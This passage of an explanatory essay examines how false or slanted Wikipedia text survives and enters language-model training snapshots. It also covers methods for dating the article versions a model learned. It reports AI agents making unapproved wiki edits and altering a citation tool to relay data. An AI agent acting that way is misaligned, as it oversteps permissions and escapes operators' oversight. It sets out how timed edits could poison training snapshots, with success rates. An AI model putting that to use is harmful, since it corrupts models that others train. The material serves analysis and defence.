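2. A journalist or author reads the article and repeats the claim without naming Wikipedia.
3. Another editor notices that the claim lacks a source, searches for one and finds the newspaper or book.
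4. That editor adds it to the article as a reference.
5. Later writers see a sourced statement, repeat it with more confidence, and so supply further references.

Only the first person may have done anything dishonest, and a typing error would start the loop just as well.

Eric Randall's New Yorker article *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (2014) traces how a made-up name spread from Wikipedia to other publications. In July 2008 a student named Dylan Breves edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name Breves had invented as a private joke. About a year later the phrase was on hundreds of websites, and it later appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book published by the University of Chicago. When Randall wrote about it in May 2014, the name was still in the Wikipedia article, which by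 then cited a 2010 Telegraph piece as evidence.

In 2008, any editor could have deleted the nickname as unsourced, with little ground for objection. By 2014, deleting it meant overruling a national newspaper. The usual check would have strengthened the case for keeping it. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, a reader who opens the cited source must be able to find the claim there. The Telegraph article passes that test even though it got the claim from Wikipedia, because the policy doesn't require editors to check where a source got its information.

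A made-up nickname, unlike a wrong birth year, becomes real if enough people use it. If thousands of people call the animal a Brazilian aardvark, then that is one of its nicknames.

Putting the sources in order of time exposes most loops. The first step is to find the earliest version of the page that contains the claim, which tools such as WikiBlame can do by searching the page's history. The next is to list every source for the claim with its date of publication. If an independent source is older than the edit, the claim did not start on that page. If every source is younger, the claim may be circular. Randall found no trace of "Brazilian aardvark" online before July 2008. For Varnestad, an editor might draw up this list:

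| Date | Source | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Newspaper interview | 1947 |
| November 2022 | Wikipedia edit | 1974 |
| February 2023 | Biography database | 1974 |
| May 2023 | Trade magazine profile | 1974 |

An editor who counts sources will choose 1974, because two outside sources support it and one doesn't. Checking the dates would show that both supporting sources appeared after the Wikipedia edit and that the only older source disagrees. Training a language model on plain text is more like counting sources than checking their dates.

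The test can fail in both directions. A biography published in 2025 might have taken the year 1974 from a parish register, so a late source is only a reason to ask where its author got the information. An early date can also be misleading, since websites change old pages without updating the date, and a new edition of an old book may contain new mistakes. Translators sometimes copy a claim from another language edition of Wikipedia, and then the search has to start with that edition. For subjects that newspapers covered mainly before the web, finding nothing online from before the edit is very weak evidence that the claim began there.

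Some hoaxes spread from Wikipedia into other publications without Wikipedia then citing those publications. Kumar and colleagues report that at least one non-fiction book presented Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal Australian god, as a real deity before the hoax came to light in March 2015. They do not report that Wikipedia then cited the book.

Automated publishing could speed up the loop considerably. The French news site Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely machine-generated. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 references on Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of them. Some of those references may support true statements, and the count does not show how many of the claims began on Wikipedia. But a site that produces articles with a language model may repeat something the model learned from Wikipedia, without anyone there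 reading Wikipedia, and an editor may then cite the result.

### Edit wars

In the cases so far, the false or slanted text stayed on the page until somebody removed it. In an edit war, editors repeatedly undo one another's changes, so a statement may appear and disappear dozens of times and have no single survival time.

The standard way to find such wars comes from Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia*. It starts from reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of the page exactly, which software can detect by looking for identical versions. Plain revert counts would mostly pick up vandalism and its removal. The researchers instead looked for mutual reverts, where editor i has reverted editor j and j has also reverted i. Their score for an article is

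M = E × ( the sum of min(Nᵢ, Nⱼ) over all mutually reverting pairs, leaving out the largest term ).

N is the number of edits an editor has made to the article, and E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts. The formula uses the smaller of the two edit counts, so a fight between two regular contributors scores highly, while one between a regular and a vandal who has made few edits adds almost nothing. Dropping the largest term stops a feud between two people from making an article look widely disputed.

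Suppose four editors are fighting over the article on Varnestad's cracked bridge. A has made 120 edits to it, B 80, C 10 and D 3. A and B have reverted each other, as have A and C, and B and D. The smaller edit counts in these pairs are 80, 10 and 3. Leaving out the 80 gives a sum of 13, which is multiplied by the number of editors, four, to give an M of 52. Including the 80 would raise M to 372, of which 320 would come from A and B.

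Yasseri and colleagues followed the score M over each article's history and found that conflicts develop in three broad ways. In some articles the score climbs and then levels off because the editors reach a lasting agreement. In others it rises in steps, with periods of peace between them. In a third group it never stops rising. A few editors do most of the fighting, so an edit war may end because one of them gives up or gets blocked. Wikipedia normally blocks people who revert the same page more than three times in 24 hours.

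Administrators can also stop an edit war by protecting the page, which freezes whichever version is live. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, alleges that Kremlin-aligned editors exploit this by wearing down their opponents and getting pages locked at favourable times. Its main example is the article on Kaja Kallas, the former prime minister of Estonia, but it gives no dates and doesn't identify the frozen versions. Page histories and protection logs are public, so anyone could check the claim.

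M is a good measure of how fierce a dispute is and a poor measure of exposure. Imagine that one side inserts a slanted paragraph at eight o'clock every morning. If the other side removes it at eight every evening, the paragraph is on the page half of the time. If they remove it within 20 minutes, it is there 1.4% of the time. The number of reverts, and therefore M, is the same in both cases. For exposure, the useful quantity is

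holding share = total time that a version was live ÷ length of the dispute.

When editors repeatedly remove and restore a paragraph, the probability that a snapshot taken at a random moment during the dispute includes the paragraph equals the share of that time it was live. The snapshot contains only the text that was live at that moment, so a reader can't tell from it that the paragraph was missing an hour earlier.

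### Organised editing

Everything above assumes that someone on the site is willing and able to remove bad text. On the Croatian-language Wikipedia, a group of like-minded administrators who wanted the slanted text there controlled the edition from at least 2011 until 2020, according to an assessment that the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned from an outside expert and published in 2021. They blocked editors who disagreed, and articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as an ally of Nazi Germany. Croatia's education minister publicly warned students against the edition in 2013, but the wider Wikimedia community took about seven more years to end the group's control.

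Capture of this kind produces the longest-lasting slant discussed here, and it makes the usual measures of survival unreliable. Few reverts normally suggest that editors accept a text, but in a captured edition they may mean that the critics have been blocked. Every monthly snapshot over those nine years, more than a hundred in all, would contain the controlling group's version of history, apparently uncontested. English Wikipedia has far more editors and would be much harder to control in this way, though a small group can still dominate a neglected article.

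#### Paid edits for Portland's clients

Paid editors on the large editions have to avoid attention instead. In January 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported that the London public relations firm Portland Communications had outsourced favourable Wikipedia edits for its clients. According to Briefly's *Prominent PR firm accused of commissioning favourable changes to Wikipedia pages*, the Bureau said it had evidence of edits made on Portland's behalf between 2016 and 2024, many of them made by a company called Web3 Consulting up to 2021. Portland has said it has no relationship with that company.

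The alleged edits mostly shifted emphasis or omitted information. Air Mail's *Inside the Wiki Laundry* lists some of the Bureau's findings: the editors buried references to critical reporting on Qatar before the 2022 World Cup, obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen, and favoured one side in Libya's political conflict. They also removed evidence that AGRA, an African farming programme funded by the Gates Foundation, had failed in its mission.

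Wikipedia banned a network of 26 "sockpuppets", accounts that one person runs while pretending to be several, on suspicion of paid editing. U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* reports the ban and says the AGRA edits were reversed after the violations came to light. U.S. Right to Know campaigns on food and farming, but the ban and the reversal can be checked against Wikipedia's own records. The Bureau alleges that Portland commissioned the edits, which page histories cannot settle because they do not show who paid.

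The alleged activity ran from 2016 to 2024, and individual edits may have lasted anywhere from a few days to most of that period. Small changes are more likely to last. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that such edits make a narrative credible "precisely because they are hardly noticeable", according to Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026). Deletions are especially hard to notice because they leave no false sentence on the page for an editor to check. To measure how long an omission survives, a researcher has to find the edit that removed the passage and check when, if ever, somebody restored it.

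#### The birthplaces of 600 Estonians

In December 2025 an editor using the name "Gigman" spent long hours changing biographies on the English Wikipedia. The articles on over 600 people born between 1940 and 1991, including Kallas, had listed Estonia as the birthplace but now listed the Estonian Soviet Socialist Republic. *Pro-Russian Narratives Target Wikipedia, Marking a Dangerous Trend for AI Chatbot Data* (Frolova, 2026) cites Le Monde and the Estonian journalist Ronald Liive for these details. Liive calls the changes an attempt to rewrite the country's history. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that the changes followed from a consensus that volunteers had reached over six weeks.

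The motive for the changes is in dispute, but their scale does not seem to be. EUvsDisinfo describes them as part of a coordinated Kremlin-aligned campaign and refers to "multiple investigations" without naming them. It also has an interest in the matter, since it belongs to the EU's diplomatic service, which Kallas has headed since December 2024. The wording can't settle the question either. Moscow did administer the territory as a Soviet republic in those years, but Estonia, the EU and many other governments regard that rule as an illegal occupation. An editor could choose either label in good faith, even if a propagandist might choose one of them for political reasons.

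The claimed consensus affects exposure more than the motive does. Nearly every editor who sees vandalism will remove it, but volunteers who have agreed on a wording will tend to restore it when somebody changes it, so it can last until a new discussion reaches a different result. A later snapshot would also contain the same label in hundreds of biographies, so a model trained on it could learn a pattern as well as 600 separate facts.

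### Machine-written text

Language models have made plausible encyclopedia text very easy to produce, but volunteers still have to check it by hand. Estimates of how much AI-generated text is on Wikipedia depend heavily on what the researchers count.

Brooks (2024) ran two AI detectors on recently created articles, after setting them to flag only 1% of articles from before the release of GPT-3.5. They flagged over 5% of new English articles, and a smaller share of German, French and Italian ones. The true share could be lower or higher than the flagged share:

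flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × 1%.

A flagged share of 5% would mean a true share of about 4% if the detectors caught every machine-written article, and about 8% if they caught only half. The study predates current models and rules, so its figure is a starting point but a poor guide to the present.

More recent numbers cover narrower groups. Wiki Education, an American non-profit that helps university classes edit Wikipedia, checks its participants' contributions with Pangram, a detector of AI-generated text. The flagged share peaked in the spring term of 2025 and fell to just above 10% after the organisation began intervening. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises, so these figures are weak evidence of how much AI-generated text is in published articles.

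The count is more reliable on the Korean Wikipedia because WikiVault, a tool built by the community, labels its own edits. It uses a language model mainly to translate articles from English. Song and colleagues found that only 55 editors used it in its first ten months, yet it accounted for 11.1% of new articles and 27.0% of added content. Most were experienced editors working openly, and nothing suggests that their articles were generally bad. But they began to add text faster than the community could review it, and editors eventually put limits on the tool. Song and colleagues also found that the translations carried over English editors' judgements about what to include. Correcting an English article does not correct its translation, so an error or slant copied this way can survive in Korean after it is fixed in English.

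In March 2026 the English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that bans adding text from chatbots. It allows AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting, though Wiki Education discourages both. The guideline gives editors a reason to remove chatbot text, but identifying it is the slow part. An English Wikipedia rule called G15 permits quick deletion of pages with clear signs of machine generation, but a high score from a detector is not enough. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes how volunteers check the rest by looking for suspicious phrasing, reviewing what else the same account has added, and opening the cited sources one at a time.

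Much of the trouble is with the sources. In the article on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, a machine-written passage cited real German and French works that were off the subject, and the French one was about a different species. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the volunteer project that cleans up such text, told IEEE Spectrum in October 2026 that models often find a genuine source and then misdescribe it. Wiki Education has seen the same problem. When Pangram flags a passage, Wiki Education's staff remove it from the live article and ask the contributor to quote the paragraph that supports each claim.

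This kind of failure is almost the opposite of circular citation. The beetle passage fails as soon as somebody opens the references, whereas the Brazilian aardvark passes that check. How long machine-written errors last therefore depends on how often anyone opens the references, which may be very seldom for an obscure beetle. There do not seem to be good measurements of their survival yet, though sampling page histories would provide them. Based on the hoax figures, my guess is that patrollers catch the obvious cases within hours and a small remainder lasts for months or years. The remainder may be larger than it was for hoaxes, since machine-written text now comes with neat formatting and a full set of footnotes, which used to take a hoaxer some effort.

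AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can also edit Wikipedia without a person pasting in text. On 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed unapproved edits by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but that nobody had sought approval for these. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

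None of the edits was on a page visible to general readers, and almost all were tests in sandboxes, or practice areas, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation believes the agents wanted to use to relay data from other sites. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they tried the same with a note-taking service but failed. A training set that keeps only encyclopedia articles would contain none of these edits, however long they stayed up.

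## Estimating whether an edit is captured in a training snapshot

Survival times convert directly into an estimate of how many snapshots contain a bad edit. If the edit comes at a random point in Wikimedia's publishing schedule, then on average

number of snapshots containing the text = survival time ÷ interval between snapshots.

Text that lasts for less time than the interval between snapshots has only some probability of being captured. Until January 2026, Wikimedia published snapshots of English Wikipedia twice a month, or every 365 hours on average. An edit that lasted 2.5 hours therefore had a chance of 2.5 ÷ 365, or about 0.7%, of being in a snapshot. Slanted text that lasted a year was in about 24 snapshots.

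| Text lasts | Two snapshots a month | One snapshot a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 2.5 hours | 0.7% | 0.34% |
| 1 day | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| 1 month | 2 copies | 1 copy |
| 1 year | 24 copies | 12 copies |

On either schedule, a passage that lasts a year produces as many snapshot copies as about 3,500 edits that last 2.5 hours each. A developer may use only one snapshot, so the passage won't necessarily appear 24 times in a model's training data, but a snapshot from any date in that year would include it.

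Publishing Wikipedia snapshots monthly rather than more often does not reduce the false text in any one snapshot, because the amount on the site at a random moment does not depend on how often the site is copied. False text that stays up for a long time is therefore a larger risk to a training set than text that is soon removed, unless people time their edits to the snapshots.

### Edits timed to the schedule

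Carlini and colleagues were the first to analyze timed edits. Someone who edits an article just before Wikimedia copies it can get false text into the snapshot, even if a volunteer removes it within the hour. The researchers call this frontrunning.

The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia and worked from published snapshots and public records of other people's edits. They found that articles were copied into snapshots regularly enough for an outsider to time an edit to within about an hour of the copying, on average. To see how many edits would survive that long, they took all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by phrases that editors often use in edit summaries. About 32% of the reverts came more than an hour after the edit. The true share is probably higher, because the method assumes that each revert undid only the edit just before it, even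 when the damage was older.

A timed edit fails if it is made after the article is copied or if someone reverts it before then. Carlini and colleagues accounted for both possibilities and made cautious assumptions where the copying time was uncertain. They estimated that an attacker could get false text into the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles.

The same analysis of 35 other language editions gave estimates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 were more exposed than the English edition. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the copying more predictable. Some of the lowest figures, such as those for Slovak and Slovenian, partly reflect the cautious method, which gives very low estimates where edits are rare, so they are poor evidence that those editions are safe. Multilingual training sets also tend to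 rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

The researchers do not expect anyone to reach these rates, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans the IP addresses of those who abuse it. The estimate also assumes the best possible timing, which the researchers could choose only because they already had the data, though they consider this a minor problem. However, they allowed the attacker only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts could raise the odds.

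The limits on editing probably matter most. To corrupt 6.5% of articles, an attacker would have to edit all of English Wikipedia's roughly seven million articles within about a day. Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted about 174,000 edits of all kinds across the whole site on 15 March 2026, in *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*. The attack would need about forty times as many edits, and volunteers would be very likely to notice.

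The 6.5% is more useful as the average chance that a single timed edit enters the snapshot. That is roughly ten times the chance for an untimed edit that lasts 2.5 hours. It is a serious risk for a targeted article, since one false sentence may be all the attacker wants. The risk is still much greater from text that nobody removes, which is certain to be in the snapshot.

### Random order and holding periods

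Carlini and colleagues propose two defences. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that nobody can tell when a given article's turn will come. Suppose the copying takes 24 hours and volunteers remove a false edit after 2.5 hours, the average that the researchers give for English Wikipedia. The chance that the copying of that article falls within those 2.5 hours is

2.5 ÷ 24 ≈ 10.5%,

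which leaves about 89.5% of articles protected.

This estimate is slightly optimistic given the researchers' own data. Volunteers undid half of the edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. If 10% lasted more than 24 hours and another 22% lasted more than one hour, edits stayed up for an average of at least 2.6 hours of a 24-hour window, so protection is at most 89%. If that 22% typically lasted six hours, protection would be about 84%. The calculation also assumes that the attacker does not use other accounts to restore the text after each removal.

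Spreading the copying over a whole month would cut the chance of capturing the 2.5-hour edit to 0.34%, the same as if the attacker had not timed it. But articles in the same snapshot could then be a month apart, so a person might be alive in one article and dead in another.

The other defence is a holding period, which works in three steps:

1. Wikimedia copies the article but does not publish the copy.
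2. It waits for a set time while volunteers review recent edits as usual.
3. It applies the changes and reverts that trusted editors made in the meantime, then publishes the result.

Without the restriction to trusted editors, an attacker could use the waiting time to remove true statements. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the waiting time from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%, leaving one-fifth as many in the snapshot.

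Reverts look much slower in xcollazo's count, which covers 467 million reverted edits on all of Wikimedia's sites up to March 2026.

| Time since the edit | Share of reverts made by then |
|---|---|
| 48 hours | 55% |
| 7 days | 62% |
| 30 days | 70% |
| 90 days | 77% |
| 1 year | 87% |

These figures are too pessimistic for vandalism on English Wikipedia. They include every exact return to an earlier version of a page, even if it removed nothing false, and they cover sites that work quite differently. On the Norwegian Nynorsk edition of Wiktionary, Wikimedia's dictionary project, 99.6% of reverts came in a later calendar month than the edit. Still, longer holds seem to bring diminishing returns. Extending a hold from two days to thirty would catch only another 15% of these edits and make everyone who uses the snapshot wait four more weeks.

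### Text that neither defence stops

Both defences rely on somebody removing the text soon, so they do almost nothing about text that lasts. In the earlier example, 99 acts of vandalism last five minutes each and one false birth year lasts twelve months. If an attacker had timed all 100 edits to coincide with the copying, a one-day hold would remove 99 of them. But if the edits came at random times, it would remove only about 0.4% of the false text in an average snapshot.

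Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could target quieter articles or languages with fewer moderators, or make gradual changes that look valid to a human reviewer. Hoaxes that survive their first day and paid edits that subtly shift an article's emphasis pose the same problem. In an edition controlled by a group of biased editors, such as the Croatian Wikipedia before 2020, a holding period could make matters worse, because it would apply the reverts of the trusted editors who maintain the slant.

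Neither defence covers copies of Wikipedia text that reach the training set through web crawls. Common Crawl has no trusted version of a page to compare against and no editor to catch a bad change. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might trust content only if it appears on many different sites. This would make an attack more expensive, but mirrors and circular citations can spread a false claim to many sites even without an attack.

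### How Wikimedia publishes its data now

Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before Carlini and colleagues published their paper. There is no public sign that Wikimedia has since adopted either defence, though it has changed how it makes snapshots. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on its public task tracker, records a decision on 12 January 2026 to release files from a new export system and end the mid-month snapshots.

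The new system records page changes in a stored table and writes the monthly files from it. The Wikimedia Phabricator pages *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* and *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* list the aims as simpler code, more reliable exports and guaranteed service levels. Neither mentions random order or a holding period. A holding period should be easier to add to this design, since Wikimedia could apply later reverts to the stored text before writing the files. Delaying publication without applying those reverts would not help.

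The 6.5% estimate describes the 2022 system, and nobody seems to have repeated it for the new one. The old system still produces a widely used file of current articles, and Wikimedia has no plan to remove it, so the exposure of developers who download that file may not have changed.

Developers can pay for weekly or daily snapshots, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API*. Daily snapshots start at $5 per gigabyte, according to its pricing page. The English articles came to about 142 gigabytes in August 2025, so one copy would cost roughly $710 at that rate. A newer snapshot includes more recent corrections, but volunteers have had less time to find recent errors. Snapshots can also contain a few articles that editors have already deleted, which disappear only in the next snapshot.

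Wikimedia Enterprise lets customers decide whether and how long to wait before using an edit. Its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests using the revert-risk score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next revision. Waiting for another revision is a weaker safeguard than waiting for a review, because the next editor may fix a comma and leave a false date in place. Enterprise does not screen the text for customers. Its *What are Credibility Signals* stresses that the scores and editor details are not filters or judgements about which edits are good.

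### How long old snapshots stay in use

A developer can keep using a snapshot for years. The Olmo 3 team used a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in a model they published in 2025. There does not seem to be a survey of how common this is.

The closest measurement is of downloads of image datasets. For a year from August 2022, Carlini and colleagues monitored requests for files listed in older image datasets. People were still downloading three face datasets released between 2010 and 2015 at least three times a month each, and a captioned collection from 2018 at least 29 times a month. These datasets are lists of web links, so each download fetches whatever is at the link at the time, whereas an old Wikipedia snapshot always has the same text. The figures show that researchers still download old datasets, but not how long language model developers keep a particular copy of Wikipedia.

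Copies of a snapshot can remain available after its publisher deletes the original. In 2017, Wikimedia was removing its dumps after about six months, according to the description of *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017*, an archive that researchers made so that others could reproduce their work. That archive contains editing records rather than article text, but anyone can keep a copy of the text in the same way. Wikimedia also offers a dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and Wikimedia Enterprise notes that this copy changes only when Wikimedia republishes it.

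An old snapshot has an advantage because later edits to its articles are already public. Each article in an Enterprise snapshot carries the number of the version it came from, so a developer can check whether editors have since reverted that version. This amounts to a holding period equal to the snapshot's age, and it requires nothing from Wikimedia. The check still misses false text that editors removed by rewriting a paragraph instead of restoring an earlier version, and false text that nobody has noticed yet.

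## Finding out which version of an article a model learned

Snapshots, crawls and mirrors can put several versions of the same article into one training set. The reported cutoff, the date a developer gives for the end of a model's training data, does not show which version most affected the model. The date is also not very reliable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that some developers publish none, and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

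Cheng and colleagues proposed in *Dated Data* that a model has an effective cutoff for each source, which is the date of the version that the model matches best. These cutoffs can differ between sources, and the one for Wikipedia is often years earlier than the model's reported cutoff.

### Perplexity month by month

A model usually has lower perplexity on text it trained on, or on something very similar. Cheng and colleagues used this to date a model's Wikipedia text without seeing its training data:

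1. They took about 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles and downloaded a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, which makes 85 versions per article.
2. They measured the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results (about 125 articles at each end) and averaged the rest. This removes oddities such as a page that was only a redirect for a month.
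4. They rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, because raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models:

   relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) ÷ (highest average − lowest average).

5. They took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

Suppose a tester applies this to four versions of the article on Odile Varnestad. The example uses only one article, so its invented figures go directly into the formula without trimming or averaging.

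| Version | Birth year in the article | Perplexity | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 1947 | 13.0 | 0.50 |
| January 2021 | 1947 | 12.0 | 0 |
| January 2023 | 1974 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| January 2025 | 1947 | 14.0 | 1 |

The model matches the January 2021 version best, but that does not show that it learned 1947. The year alone might account for only the difference between 12.50 and 12.54. Nearly all the variation in the table would come from other edits, such as a rewritten opening or a new paragraph about a bridge.

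Rescaling also hides how deep the minimum is. Perplexities of 12.010, 12.000, 12.005 and 12.020 would give the same last column, even though they barely differ. Cheng and colleagues accept that the minimum is not always sharp and recommend reading the result as a spread of dates. A tester should therefore publish the raw averages too.

### Results for models released up to 2024

The models in the study are now several generations old, but many of their developers released the training data, so Cheng and colleagues could look for the reasons behind the dates. They indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text and searched it for each article. They then compared the ten best matches with every monthly version of the article. If a match differed from some version by less than 20%, they counted it as a copy and assigned it to the closest month. Because they checked only ten matches per article,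 they may have undercounted copies of widely copied articles.

| Model | Wikipedia snapshot in training | Version matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J (trained on the Pile) | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | none | around January 2020 |

The models trained on the Pile best matched Wikipedia text from close to the date of their snapshot. RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's first LLaMA model, best matched text nearly four years older than its snapshot. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training set were versions from before 2023, and its perplexity was lowest on text from around the dates most common among those versions.

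FalconRW was trained only on web pages, excluding wikipedia.org. Its perplexity still differed clearly between versions of Wikipedia articles, and was low for versions from late 2019 to early 2021, because its training data included copies from other sites.

Cheng and colleagues got a simpler result with news articles. They tested 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. For models trained on the Pile, perplexity rose on articles from early 2020, when the Pile's web data ends. Unlike a Wikipedia article, a news story mostly stays as published, so there are few older versions a model could learn instead.

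Larger and smaller models trained on the same data reached their minimum at the same date, and the method's results stayed consistent with as few as 100 articles.

### Old text in new crawls

A crawl from 2023 includes pages that nobody had updated for years. Cheng and colleagues found that such a crawl holds many Wikipedia versions dating back to 2016. Adding newer crawls therefore adds more old text along with some new text.

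Crawlers also return to the same addresses. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes FalconRW's training data, reports heavy overlap between crawls, with repeat visits to pages whose content had not changed. Some developers choose to keep these repeats. FineWeb, a large open collection of web text, was deduplicated only within each crawl. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that also keeping just one document per web address across all crawls removed 71.5% of the tokens, and that models trained on the remainder did worse.

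Many repeats survive. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 79 million English articles by state media from FineWeb. Keeping only the latest copy from each address left 21 million, so the average address had contributed nearly four copies. State media pages seldom change, which makes most of these repeats redundant. But a Wikipedia article crawled four times over several years could contribute four different versions, three of them out of date.

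### Near-duplicates that filters miss

Cheng and colleagues found that software for removing duplicates often misses old versions of an article because of trivial differences, even though most of the text is the same. FalconRW's data contained two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty with a passage that differed only in its footnote numbers, such as [147] in one and [148] in the other. C4, a collection made from one crawl in April 2019, kept two documents on the actress Natalie Portman that differed only in spacing and line breaks, although its makers meant to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage.

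Exact copies can also remain in training data. One version of the Adam Sandler article appeared ten times in RedPajama's web data, even though the dataset's developers had removed duplicate paragraphs. The official Wikipedia snapshot typically supplied each article once.

Other copies survive because many developers, like the Olmo 3 team, look for some duplicates only within each portion of the data. The number of copies left then depends on how the developer divided the data, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

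Successfully removing duplicates can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier. Cheng and colleagues compared the standard Pythia model with one trained on a deduplicated Pile, which did not include the two extra copies of the Pile's Wikipedia snapshot. The second model lacked the standard model's sharp minimum at March 2020 and matched an earlier date.

Suppose the data contains three copies of an article's newest version and two older versions from the web. The newest version makes up 60% of the copies, and this repetition keeps the model up to date. A filter detects the three identical copies and deletes two, but it misses the accidental repetition of the older versions because their wording differs. The newest version then makes up only a third of the remaining copies.

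### What a correction has to outnumber

As a first approximation, a correction competes with every copy of the article made before it:

corrected share = corrected copies ÷ (corrected copies + stale copies).

Suppose a training set contains ten copies of an article. Eight predate the correction, and the other two, the snapshot and a recent web page, include it. The corrected share is 20%. Including the snapshot three times would raise it to 33%, and including it seven times would raise it to 50%. Deleting six of the stale copies would also raise it to 50%, with less text to train on.

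Repetition is a limited remedy. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which returns diminished rapidly once documents were repeated more than a handful of times. A model also doesn't simply adopt the version that appears in most of its documents. The share indicates how much a correction has to overcome, and when it is low, updating the snapshot may not be enough.

Stale copies can also help, because they reduce the influence of new errors as well as new corrections. RedPajama's snapshot dates from March 2023, when the Varnestad article wrongly gave 1974. If her article had followed the general pattern, most of its copies would have predated the November 2022 mistake and given 1947. The model would then probably have favoured the right year because its data was out of date. Old copies would instead reinforce an error or slant that had stood since 2015, since nearly all of them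 would repeat it.

Some developers now try to keep the newest copy. *RedPajama* (2024), a successor to the data described above, removed duplicates from its web collection by working backwards from the newest crawl. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that under a similar rule, fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. These rules, like the Olmo 3 team's, can still favor old text over new if the old text is on a recently crawled mirror. Olmo 3 would be a good test of such rules because its data is open, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of its effective cutoff.

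### Newer models

The closest thing to an update is *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the perplexity method on five later models, all with training data that runs to December 2023.

| Model | Wikipedia version matched best |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | November 2020 |
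| Llama 3.2 3B | May 2019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | May 2019 |

The mismatch therefore persisted in these models. The 18-month gap between the two sizes of Llama 3.2 is a reason to treat the exact months with caution.

Van Adrichem and colleagues compared these dates with dates from a grammar test. They gave each model openings such as "In 2019 there" and found the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. Across 13 models, this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method.

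Van Adrichem and colleagues present the 2.71-year gap as an error, which is fair if the aim is to find when a model's training data ends. For tracing a Wikipedia edit, much of that gap may be useful information, because a model's Wikipedia text can be older than its newest training data. OLMo 2 7B used verbs as if the year were 2024 but predicted Wikipedia text from 2018 best, and both measurements could be right. The comparison also has a small flaw, because it lists March 2020 as the best match for Pythia models trained without duplicates, although Cheng and colleagues found an earlier date for such a model. Van Adrichem and colleagues read the older results from a chart that covers standard Pythia, so they may have used the wrong version's date.

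Their factual questions also suggest that a model trained on recent text may still give old answers. They asked the OLMo 2 models about 18 things that change regularly, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the answer current in 2023 for only 4% of the prompts, and a real but older answer for 81%. This fits the idea that old text dominates, though an untuned model may also just continue the sentence as an old web page would.

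### Models that do not reveal probabilities

The perplexity method needs the probability that a model gives to each token of a supplied text. Anyone can obtain these probabilities from a model with open weights, but many commercial services do not provide them. Open weights often come without the training data, as *What Carries Forward?* (2026) notes. A tester may therefore find that a model matches the 2019 version of an article but be unable to find out why.

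For closed models, researchers instead ask about events with known dates. For *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used software to find the dates where the average score changed abruptly. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for events from February 2023 onward, and to 0.05 for events from December 2024 onward. The second drop is close to the January 2025 cutoff that Anthropic reported. The researchers suggest that the first may reflect separate stages of training.

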